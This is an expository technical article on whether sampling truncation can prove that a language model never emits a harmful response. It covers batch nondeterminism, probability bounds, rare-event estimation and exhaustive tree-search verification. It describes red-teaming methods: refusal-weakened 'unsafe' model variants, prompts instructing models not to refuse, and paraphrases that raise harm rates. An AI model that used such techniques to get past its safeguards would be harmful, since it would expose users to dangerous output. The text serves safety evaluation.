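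*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digits matters only when the top two tokens are almost tied. In the first example, "I" is 30 times as probable as "Sure", so a rounding error could hardly reverse their order. If two openings were almost equally likely, the batch size could determine which one greedy decoding picks, and every later token would depend on that choice.

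Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a much smaller test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding. The response was the same when the prompt ran alone, in a batch of 32 and in a batch of 128, but differed from token 58 onwards in a batch of 8.

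The amount of variation differs between models and services. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses at temperature zero to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time when researchers repeated the same prompt at temperature zero.

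Most of these changes don't turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave three small models the same prompts under different batch conditions with greedy decoding. The safety label from an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of comparisons. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the suspected changes by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were refusals in different words. This lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, although it depends on one person's judgement. Larsen's table gives much higher rates for temperature zero, 4.9% to 12.0%, but it counts any change between three labels over five runs and includes the judge's errors.

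In a larger test of 15 models, Kadadekar found rates between 0% and 2.39%, depending on the model. Responses changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times, so the variation did not consistently make responses more harmful. But a guarantee that rules out harmful responses fails if even one variant is harmful, and a tester who judges a single greedy response can't be sure that a busier server would return the same one.

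Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the additions whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's responses were identical. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which a label had appeared to change, 22 changed again in ordinary vLLM and none changed with the fixed order. Fixing the order makes the model slower. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for LMSYS's version.

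Even then, the response is fixed only for one combination of hardware and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics chip or version of PyTorch, the library that runs the model's arithmetic, may return different numbers. An operator relying on a greedy response that a tester has judged harmless would therefore have to retest after changing either one.

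## How often would a surviving harmful response appear?

A harmful response that survives truncation has a positive probability at any temperature above zero, and the higher that probability, the more likely someone is to see the response. Renormalisation can raise the probability but never lowers it.

### Dividing by the kept masses

Write mₜ for the kept mass at step t along the path of a surviving response y. By the chain rule, the probability of y after truncation is

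Q(y) = P(y) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

where P(y) is its probability before truncation at the same temperature. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, give an equivalent formula for any method that edits the next-token probabilities and then renormalises them. The formula assumes that temperature comes before truncation. In llama.cpp's default order, each step has a further factor.

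In the first example, the opening "I can" had a probability of about 0.014 with k = 2. This is its original probability of 0.0135 divided by both 0.96 and 0.995, the total probabilities of the tokens kept at each step.

Truncation raises the probability of some surviving responses much more than others. Suppose a refusal and a harmful answer are each ten steps long. The refusal has a probability of 0.010 and a kept mass of 0.99 at each step, while the harmful answer has a probability of 0.008 and a kept mass of 0.90. After truncation, the refusal has a probability of about 0.011 and the harmful answer about 0.023, so the harmful answer becomes more likely than the refusal. Tan and colleagues warn that renormalising at every step can make undesirable texts more frequent in this way. Stock refusals may gain especially little, because one token usually has nearly all the probability at each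 step.

### The upper limit under nucleus truncation

Nucleus truncation keeps tokens until their total reaches p, so every kept mass is at least p. Over n tokens the product of the kept masses is then at least pⁿ, and no response can become more than 1/pⁿ times as likely as before. Adding up all the harmful responses of at most n tokens gives

Q(H) ≤ P(H) / pⁿ

where P(H) is the chance of harm without truncation. The table shows the factor 1/pⁿ.

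| p | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 169 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 38,000 | 7.6 × 10²² |
| 0.8 | 87 | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁴⁸ |

The inequality is a valid upper bound, but it quickly becomes useless as responses get longer. If the chance of a harmful response without truncation is one in a million, then at p = 0.9 the bound is about 8 in a million for 20-token responses and 3.8% for 100-token responses. Beyond about 131 tokens it exceeds 1 and gives no information. A smaller p also weakens the bound, even though it leaves fewer responses reachable.

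On the borderline prompt from earlier, the chance of harm was 40% without truncation and 53% at p = 0.7, close to the one-step bound of 0.40 / 0.7, or 57%. In the first example, the chance of harm was 5.2% without truncation. The two-step bound is 5.5% at p = 0.97 and 5.7% at p = 0.95, but the actual chances were 3.0% and zero.

The true chance of harm can reach the bound only if every harmful response survives and the tokens kept at each step of those responses have a total probability of exactly p. The chance is zero if every harmful response needs a token that truncation discards, and a nucleus may discard a token with a probability of up to 1 − p. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example from GPT-2, which assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". At p = 0.95 the nucleus then discards "was", although "My name was" is good English.

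The bound is loose partly because kept masses are usually larger than p. The last token added often takes the total past p, and at steps where the model is nearly certain, the kept mass is close to 1. If the geometric mean of the kept masses were 0.97, the factor over 100 tokens would be about 21 instead of 38,000.

The other reason is that much of the gain only moves probability from some harmful responses to others. Suppose every response that begins with "Sure" is harmful. Later renormalisation makes some of them more likely and others less likely, but their total probability can't exceed the renormalised probability of "Sure" at the first step. Truncation can therefore raise that total by a factor of at most 1/p, or 1.11 at p = 0.9, however long the responses are. In general, n only needs to include the tokens up to the point where the judge's label can no longer change. For a real model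 that point may come late, since some responses refuse first and comply later.

### Top-k has no comparable limit

The share of probability that top-k keeps depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, k = 10 keeps 1% of the probability and makes each remaining token 100 times as likely in a single step. The only minimum that holds for every distribution is k divided by the vocabulary size. For k = 40 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that minimum is 1/800, so two steps can make a surviving response up to 640,000 times as likely. Nucleus truncation alone always keeps at least p of the probability, but adding top-k removes that guarantee because k can cut the list short before the total reaches p.

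*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proves that a token ranked r has a probability of at most 1/r even after top-k truncation, whatever the values of k and the temperature. A response that takes the model's second choice at ten steps therefore has a probability of at most 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But this limit applies only to one exact wording of the content.

### What many samples would show

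If a harmful response has probability q, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is one in a million, a million samples have about a 63% chance of containing the response at least once. The expected number of appearances is exactly one, but some sets of a million samples contain the response more than once and about 37% don't contain it at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the expected number and the chance of at least one appearance as the same in a footnote about a million daily queries. Using N × q as the chance of an appearance in N samples is accurate only when N × q is well below 1. A 95% chance requires about three million samples.

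Services process far more requests than that. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of more than 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT. At that rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day if every message had the same risk. Most messages don't ask for anything harmful, so the actual number depends on how many do and how each one is worded.

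Testers face the opposite problem, because they usually have few samples and see no harm in them. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives an upper limit for this case. With N samples and none harmful, the upper end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/N).

| Samples, none harmful | Upper limit on the chance of harm | Chance that N samples would include a one-in-a-million response |
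|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00037% | 63% |

If the true chance of harm were 0.37%, 1,000 samples would all be clean only 2.5% of the time, which is why the method puts the upper limit there. The limit applies to one prompt and one combination of settings, and it assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Lowering the limit below one in a million would take about 3.7 million clean samples for each prompt. Even then, it would be a 95% confidence bound and could not show that harm is impossible.

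### Proven lower bounds

A search can show that harm is possible even when every sample is clean. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds on the chance of harm by searching the tree of responses to a fixed prompt. The program repeatedly picks the partial response with the highest score and branches it into the k most probable next tokens. The score combines the partial response's probability with how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the program adds that response's probability to a running total and stops extending it.

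A poor score can only make the search miss paths. The total is still a valid lower bound, because each harmful path adds probability that belongs to H and no path counts twice. Counting harmless paths too could give an upper bound, but this program doesn't do that. It also has no likelihood threshold like the one Lin and colleagues used, so a path of any probability can count.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a dangerous substance. The judge labelled a response harmful if it contained any of three ingredient names. The search and ordinary sampling could each generate up to 1,000 tokens, and sampling produced no harmful response at any setting.

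| Temperature | Proven lower bound, k = 10 | Proven lower bound, k = 20 | 95% upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

Every row shows that truncation does not guarantee the exclusion of responses this judge considers harmful. It is unsurprising that ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, because its upper limits correspond to only about 70 to 95 responses per setting, and a response with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 2.5 million samples to appear once on average. The true chance of a harmful response at T = 1 could be anywhere between the lower bound and about 5%, a range of five orders of magnitude.

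The lower bounds can be far below the true chance. In two other experiments, with Llama 3.1 8B and requests about robbery and hacking, between 2.5% and 10% of the ordinary samples at T = 1 were harmful, yet the proven bounds were all below 10⁻⁸. In one of those cases, the lower end of the sampling interval was 2.4%, about six million times the proven bound. So the small bounds in the table are not evidence that harmful responses are rare on that prompt. Ordinary sampling is much more informative when harmful responses are common, and the search helps mainly when sampling finds none.

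A bound of zero from this search doesn't show that a harmful response is impossible. For a similar request worded as legitimate, the bound for Microsoft's Phi-4 was zero at T = 0.2 and about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at T = 0.4, both with k = 10. Top-k keeps the same tokens at both temperatures, so the responses found at T = 0.4 are also reachable at T = 0.2 unless rounding removes them. The search at T = 0.2 didn't find them within its budget.

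Top-k also left a harmful path open in Phi-4. Some of the model's harmful responses began with the odd token "IAA". Nazeri and colleagues report that this token had a low probability but consistently ranked among the top ten, and that sampling it led to harmful responses. At T = 1 and k = 10, the bound for the whole prompt was only 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the true chance were close to that, users would almost certainly never see such a response, but k = 10 still could not rule one out.

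Nazeri and colleagues don't specify whether their program renormalises after top-k truncation. Their algorithm takes the next-token distribution for a given temperature and k, keeps the tokens with a probability above zero, and multiplies their probabilities along each path. If it renormalises, as standard sampling software does, the result is a lower bound on the chance of harm for the truncated sampler. If it doesn't, the products are smaller, so they are still lower bounds. However, the paper defines the chance of harm for the full distribution, without truncation, and renormalised products could exceed that chance.

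The judge is a more serious weakness because its list of words flags a refusal that mentions one of them and misses a harmful answer that uses other terms. For the robbery request, the list included everyday words such as "fire" and "tunnel". One of the reported harmful responses to the chemistry request names the substance as an ingredient of itself, so a chemist might well call it useless. The bounds give the minimum probability that the model writes a listed word, not that it gives dangerous help.

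The proof relies on the fact that once a listed word appears, the response counts as harmful whatever follows. The program can therefore stop there and count every continuation as harmful. Stopping early would not be valid with a judge that reads the whole response, because the judge could change its label if the text later retracts or corrects itself.

### Estimating rare harm

An estimate can come much closer to the true chance of harm than these lower bounds, but it lacks their certainty. Angell and colleagues first measured how much ordinary testing misses. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests, none reworded as an attack. They took one greedy response to each request, then drew 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1.

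| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from false alarms by the judge, a small classifier, since these add up over many samples, as in the search by Lin and colleagues. False alarms must be rare on at least some models, because only 17.9% of requests to Olmo 3 had a hit, but the error rate may differ between models. The results also don't isolate the effect of truncation, which might have made some of these responses unreachable.

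To avoid drawing 10,000 samples for every request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal, then draw responses from that version. Each harmful response counts with a weight

P(y) / U(y)

where P is the original model's probability for the response and U is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes a response once in 100 samples and the original would write it once in ten million, its weight is one in 100,000. The average weight of the harmful responses, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's chance of harm, and it is correct on average.

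The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It requires that the unsafe version can produce every response the original can. If the original model runs with top-k or nucleus truncation, the responses it can't produce get a weight of zero. But if the tester also truncates the unsafe version, that version may be unable to produce some responses the original still can, and the estimate will then tend to be too low, with nothing to indicate the error.

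Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which can't confirm anything much rarer than 10⁻⁴. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and no independent evidence supports those. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that the method uses harmful samples to tune the unsafe version of the model, and that these can be hard to obtain when harm is very rare. They instead change the model's weights with a training signal that needs no such samples. They tested this on events with independently verifiable probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These events were properties such as whether certain tokens appear, so the test is better evidence for the estimation method than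 for any estimate of harm.

Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response without building an unsafe model. Their method uses the original model to generate many partial responses in parallel, copies the ones that look likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep their total the same. They prove that the estimate is correct on average, no matter how the program groups the partial responses. Since every token comes from the original sampler, the method should also work with truncation.

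### When the prompt varies

All of these methods fix the prompt and measure the randomness of sampling. Real users send different prompts, and some are much riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study that second source of randomness. They give each prompt i an elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. The chance that at least one of n prompts produces it, with one response each, is

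1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

One prompt can add more risk than thousands of others combined. Suppose 99,999 prompts each have a one-in-ten-million chance of producing a harmful response and one has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one harmful response across all of them is about 6%, mostly from the single prompt. A test on 1,000 of these prompts would probably miss the riskiest one.

Jones and colleagues therefore use a smaller set of prompts to forecast the elicitation probabilities of the riskiest prompts in a larger one. They convert the ten highest probabilities in the test set to a scale where extreme values should fall on a straight line, fit the line, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. Across all their settings, 72% of the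 forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that future prompts resemble the tested ones, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

In most misuse tests, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording. Under truncation, this probability would be exactly zero for many prompts because a fixed sentence often contains a token outside the kept set. The same was true of most of the e-mails in the memorisation tests. A line fitted to untruncated probabilities may therefore give poor forecasts for a model that runs with k = 40. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 or more responses per prompt and looked for a keyword. That approach would also work under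 truncation, but it can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 100.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated the chance that each would produce a harmful response. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was about 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in the riskiest paraphrase. For Phi-4, the estimates for the same request were about 10⁻⁶ and 0.19. These are the worst of 25 versions, so they overstate the effect of a typical rewording. Even so, if a million samples of one wording contained no harmful response, we could infer almost nothing from the resulting upper limit about how the model would answer someone who worded the request differently.

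## Can anyone prove that no reachable response is harmful?

Such a proof is possible in principle, because truncation and a length limit leave a finite tree of responses that a program can search completely. If the judge labels every response in the tree harmless, the probability of harm for that prompt is exactly zero. Without truncation, no such proof can exist, because every harmful response within the length limit is reachable.

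### Checking every path

The fictional harmful request from earlier gives a tree small enough to check by hand. We again assume that responses beginning "Sure", "Here" or "I can" are harmful and all others are refusals. At p = 0.95 the sampler keeps only "I" and "Sorry" as first tokens, and after "I" it keeps only " can't". Two forward passes, each a run of the model that computes one next-token distribution, are therefore enough to show that no reachable response is harmful.

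| Step | What the program does | Probability shown to be harmless | Probability still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes the first distribution and keeps "I" (0.9375) and "Sorry" (0.0625) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Computes the distribution after "I" and keeps only " can't" | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Labels responses that begin "I can't" harmless | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | Labels responses that begin "Sorry" harmless | 1 | 0 |

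The program has nothing left to check after step 4 and has found no harmful response, so the probability of harm is zero. With k = 2, it would have found the harmful opening "I can" at step 2, and that alone would have ended the attempted proof.

The same two passes give a much weaker guarantee for the untruncated sampler. Before truncation, "I can't" has a probability of 0.882 and "Sorry" has 0.06. The program has therefore verified that 0.942 of the probability is harmless, so the chance of harm is at most 5.8%. More passes would bring this bound closer to the true figure, 5.2%, but never to zero.

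The example is easy because two tokens determine the judge's label. A real response can begin as a refusal and become harmful many tokens later, so the program has to follow every kept path to its end token or the length limit.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build such a tree for real models. At each step their program keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold or it has kept k of them, so the result is a nucleus with a cap on its size. The program then passes the tree to a model checker, which calculates the exact probability of an event in a system that moves at random between states. If the probability of the unwanted behaviour is zero, they treat that as proof that it can't occur within the tree.

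Their program sends the discarded probability to a dead end instead of renormalising, which makes every surviving response less probable than it would be in a real sampler. That doesn't affect a proof that a response is impossible, because dividing by the kept probability never changes whether a response's probability is zero.

Gross and colleagues tested continuations of at most ten tokens for gendered words, copying from a novel, positive or negative sentiment, and readability, but not for harmful answers. For a five-token continuation by Mistral-7B, with a threshold of 0.8 and k = 15, the tree had about 255,000 states. Encoding it took more than six hours, and building and checking the final model took nearly seven more.

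With the same settings and prompt, the tree for Gemma-7B had 94 states, took seven seconds to encode, and gave a probability of 0.0000 for gendered words. A proof needs this kind of result, but Gemma-7B produced no useful output for that prompt. The results also have only four decimal places, so a very small positive probability would also appear as 0.0000.

### Bounds from an unfinished search

When a tree is too large to search completely, a partial search can still give upper and lower bounds on the probability of harm. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a program that computes both. The search by Nazeri and colleagues gives only the lower bound.

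BEAVER keeps a list of texts it has not yet dealt with, starting with the empty response. It repeatedly takes the most probable text from the list. If that text is unfinished, one forward pass gives the probability of every next token, and the program adds all the extended texts to the list. If the text is a complete response, the judge labels it, which takes no forward pass. At any moment the bounds are

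lower bound on harm = Σ P(y), over the complete responses labelled harmful so far

upper bound on harm = 1 − Σ P(y), over the complete responses labelled harmless so far

The gap between them is the total probability of the texts still on the list. Each label can only narrow the gap, so a tester can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. (Wadhwa and colleagues write the bounds for the chance that a response passes the judge, which is one minus the chance of harm.)

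In the worked example, a fictional model answers a request to list files with a computer command. The judge labels a command harmful if it contains "rm", "chmod" or the name of the password file. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12, "chmod" 0.05, "cat" 0.05, and an empty response 0.03. The program expands "ls" first, then the most probable continuations. After eight passes, every text on the list has a probability below 0.08, the limit chosen for this example, and the search stops. It has found harmless complete responses with a total probability of 0.58 and one harmful response with a probability of 0.09, so the chance of harm is between 9% and 42%.

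With a judge like this, one can use Nazeri and colleagues' shortcut of labeling a text harmful as soon as a listed word appears and skipping everything after it. In the example, this saves three passes and raises the lower bound to 17%.

### Why the most probable text comes first

Wadhwa and colleagues say a search has reached tolerance ε when every text still on the list has a probability of at most ε. They prove that taking the most probable text first reaches any tolerance ε in the fewest possible forward passes, one for each unfinished text with a probability above ε.

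The proof relies on the fact that a text is never more probable than its own beginning. If a search hasn't expanded some unfinished text with probability above ε, then that text or one of its beginnings is still on the list with probability above ε, so the search isn't done. Every method must therefore expand all such texts, and a search that always expands the most probable text first expands exactly those before it stops.

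The theorem is about reaching a tolerance, which is a slightly different goal from settling the most prompts. In one comparison on Qwen3-4B, searching the most probable parts of the tree first proved 54 prompts safe. Favouring parts where the search had already found violations proved 73 safe, but used 30% more passes.

An exclusion guarantee requires a tolerance of ε = 0, because a single reachable harmful response refutes it, however rare. Every method must then expand every reachable unfinished text, so the order of expansion saves no work when the proof succeeds. The shortcut for words like "rm" doesn't help either, because it applies only to harmful texts, and there are none when the proof succeeds. A useful shortcut would have to show that some unfinished text has only harmless continuations, and few judges can do that.

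### What the program could settle

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. In the privacy task, the model completes an e-mail address, and the response counts as harmful if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron collection. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before a line that a security benchmark marks as insecure, and pattern rules are used to judge the result. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and a classifier scores the text. Each prompt also includes instructions to comply, such as an instruction not to refuse.

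Responses could be at most 16 tokens long for privacy and 32 for code and toxicity. The program could use up to 500 forward passes per prompt with a tolerance of 0.01 for privacy, and 2,500 passes with a tolerance of 0.001 for code and toxicity. It labelled a prompt "risky" if the lower bound on harm was above 10%, "safe" if the upper bound was at most 10%, and "open" otherwise.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
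|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A "safe" prompt here can still produce a harmful response up to 10% of the time, so none of these verdicts guarantees that harmful responses are unreachable. They do show that two-sided bounds can be informative on short responses. With the same budget, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as a method that drew ordinary samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones.

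Verifying the e-mail addresses took only about 19 passes per prompt because a handful of addresses had most of the probability. Code took about 1,140 passes and toxicity about 540, roughly two minutes of computing per prompt. Even so, the program left 40% to 54% of the code prompts undecided, depending on the model.

### The same search on a truncated sampler

These figures are all for sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. The program prunes its own search to keep it manageable. At each step it keeps only the 500 most probable tokens within the top 99% of the probability, and it holds at most 10,000 unfinished texts. An untruncated sampler could still choose the dropped tokens, so the program counts their probability as unresolved and includes it in the upper bound on harm. This pruned probability averaged 2.4% for code and 1.8% for toxicity.

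A truncating sampler gives the tokens it discards a probability of exactly zero, so they add nothing to the upper bound on the probability of a harmful response. The program can drop them, renormalise the rest as the sampler does, and search the smaller tree. The upper and lower bounds can then meet, and if they meet at zero, the result is an exclusion guarantee, meaning that no reachable response is harmful.

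Wadhwa and colleagues did run the search on truncated samplers, but only for Qwen3-4B and still with the 10% threshold. The table shows some of the settings they tried, with the average gap between the two bounds.

| Setting | Code: risky / safe / open | Gap | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation, T = 1 | 103 / 53 / 144 | 24.8% | 52 / 144 / 104 | 22.4% |
| p = 0.9, T = 1 | 106 / 101 / 93 | 14.5% | 50 / 159 / 91 | 16.6% |
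| p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 1.1% | 45 / 234 / 21 | 3.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 85 / 215 / 0 | 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 | 0 |

Verification took much less computation with tighter settings. In the third row, the program needed about 305 passes per code prompt, compared with 1,134 without truncation, and it settled nearly every prompt. But most of the newly settled prompts were safe, and the number of risky ones hardly fell. For 102 of the 300 code prompts, the model still had a proven chance of more than 10% of writing insecure code with both truncation and a temperature of 0.7, so no exclusion guarantee can exist for those prompts at those settings.

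The 189 safe prompts in that row don't have exclusion guarantees either, because the search stopped at a tolerance of 0.001 and the remaining gap could contain harmful responses. Under greedy decoding the chance of harm can only be zero or one, so a safe verdict means zero. The last row therefore contains 215 exclusion guarantees for code and 269 for toxicity, which took about 27 and 17 passes per prompt, respectively. These guarantees depend on the model returning the same probabilities each time. Two identical runs without truncation gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts because the probabilities varied slightly.

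Gross and colleagues searched complete trees, but not for harmful answers. Wadhwa and colleagues searched for harmful responses but stopped at a tolerance above zero. Neither paper reports a guarantee that a sampler with two or more tokens to choose from cannot produce a harmful response.

### What happens with longer responses

For a fixed tolerance ε, the number of forward passes a search needs grows at most linearly with the length limit. Texts of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. A search with a limit of L tokens therefore needs fewer than L/ε passes. For ε = 0.001, that bound is 32,000 passes at 32 tokens and two million at 2,000 tokens.

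But a long response almost never has a probability above the tolerance. If each token of a typical response had a probability of 0.8, a 32-token response would have a probability of about 0.0008, just below the tolerance in the code and toxicity tests, and a 1,000-token response would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷. The search would then end without completing any typical response, leaving nearly all the probability unresolved. The tolerance has to shrink exponentially with response length to keep the bounds useful, and the number of passes grows accordingly.

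The effect is already visible at 32 tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance for Qwen3-4B on the code prompts from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001, the average number of passes rose from 219 to 1,161 to 6,126, and the gap shrank from 39% to 25% to 15%. If that pattern continued, narrowing the gap to 1% would take very roughly 80 million passes per prompt.

Harmless responses are also hard to certify when the model can word them in many ways. In a test with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, the model decided to refuse in 301 of its reasoning texts for toxicity prompts. The program could certify the answer that followed as safe in only one of those cases. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute this to the many ways of phrasing a refusal, each with a probability below the tolerance.

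An exclusion guarantee allows no harmful responses at all, so the compute needed to check it depends on how many responses truncation leaves. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and truncation leaves two tokens at one step in ten and one token at every other step. There are then 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, reachable responses, and a computer running a billion forward passes per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them. Current models commonly write responses of several thousand tokens, so nobody can check them all this way unless truncation leaves only one token at nearly every step.

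Short stock refusals might meet that condition. If truncation leaves two tokens at five steps of a 30-token refusal and one at the rest, there are only 32 wordings to check. But this holds only if every branch stays a refusal. If one leads to "However" and a long explanation, the program has to search every continuation, and there may be as many of those as for an ordinary answer. Lin and colleagues' search, whose targets were mostly short refusals, still ran out of time on 41% to 70% of requests for the two Llama models.

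A proof for a reasoning model has to cover much more text, because the model reasons before it answers. Instead of searching the reasoning, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts per task, then ran the search on an answer of up to 32 tokens after each one. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some reasoning texts and safe after others. Proving that the answer is safe after one reasoning text therefore doesn't prove that the prompt is safe, since the model may reason differently in the next sample.

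### What one certificate covers

A completed check covers one prompt, which includes the earlier conversation and the operator's instructions. To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 at random from a large collection and estimate what share of the collection is risky. For Gemma-3-12B, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the collection's toxicity prompts are risky.

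The same method could support only a statistical claim of safety. If all 300 prompts had exclusion guarantees, the Clopper-Pearson method would give an upper limit of about 1.2% on the share of prompts in the collection that lack one. That limit would not apply to prompts outside the collection, and an attacker has no reason to pick prompts at random from the collection.

A certificate also covers only one set of weights, so a new proof is needed after fine-tuning or after an operator stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

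The judge determines what "harmful" means in the proof. The privacy judge treats a real person's address as harmless if it isn't among its 3,294 addresses, and the toxicity judge's labels depend on a classifier cutoff. In an earlier version of the toxicity test, raising that cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Both counts are correct for their cutoffs, but the guarantee doesn't cover responses that the classifier misjudges. The judge must also give the same response the same label every time, so a language model can be the judge only if it runs deterministically.

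The program treats a response that reaches the length limit as complete. If the limit is 32 tokens and the model is still writing at that point, the judge labels only those 32 tokens, and the proof doesn't cover any harmful text that would follow. A guarantee at 32 tokens therefore doesn't extend to a service that allows 4,000. It does extend to shorter limits if later text can't undo harm, because every response that continues a harmful 20-token opening would also be harmful.

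### Which other settings a proof covers

As noted earlier, an exclusion guarantee at k = 40 also covers k = 10. The same holds for any two settings where one is always at least as tight as the other. Let A and B be two settings, and suppose that after any text so far, every token A keeps is also one that B keeps:

K_A(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ⊆ K_B(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) for every text and every step t.

If a response is reachable under A, each of its tokens is in A's kept set at its step, and therefore also in B's. So every response reachable under A is also reachable under B, and if no response reachable under B is harmful, none reachable under A is either.

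The argument works because the model's next-token distribution depends on the text so far and not on the truncation setting, so A and B start from the same probabilities at every step. Lowering k meets the condition, and so does lowering p at the same temperature, as long as the software breaks ties between equally probable tokens consistently. Adding a second filter also meets it. A penalty for repeated words does not, because it changes the ranking.

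| Exclusion guarantee proved at | Also covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| k = 40 | smaller k, every positive temperature, greedy decoding, and an added nucleus | k = 41 or more |
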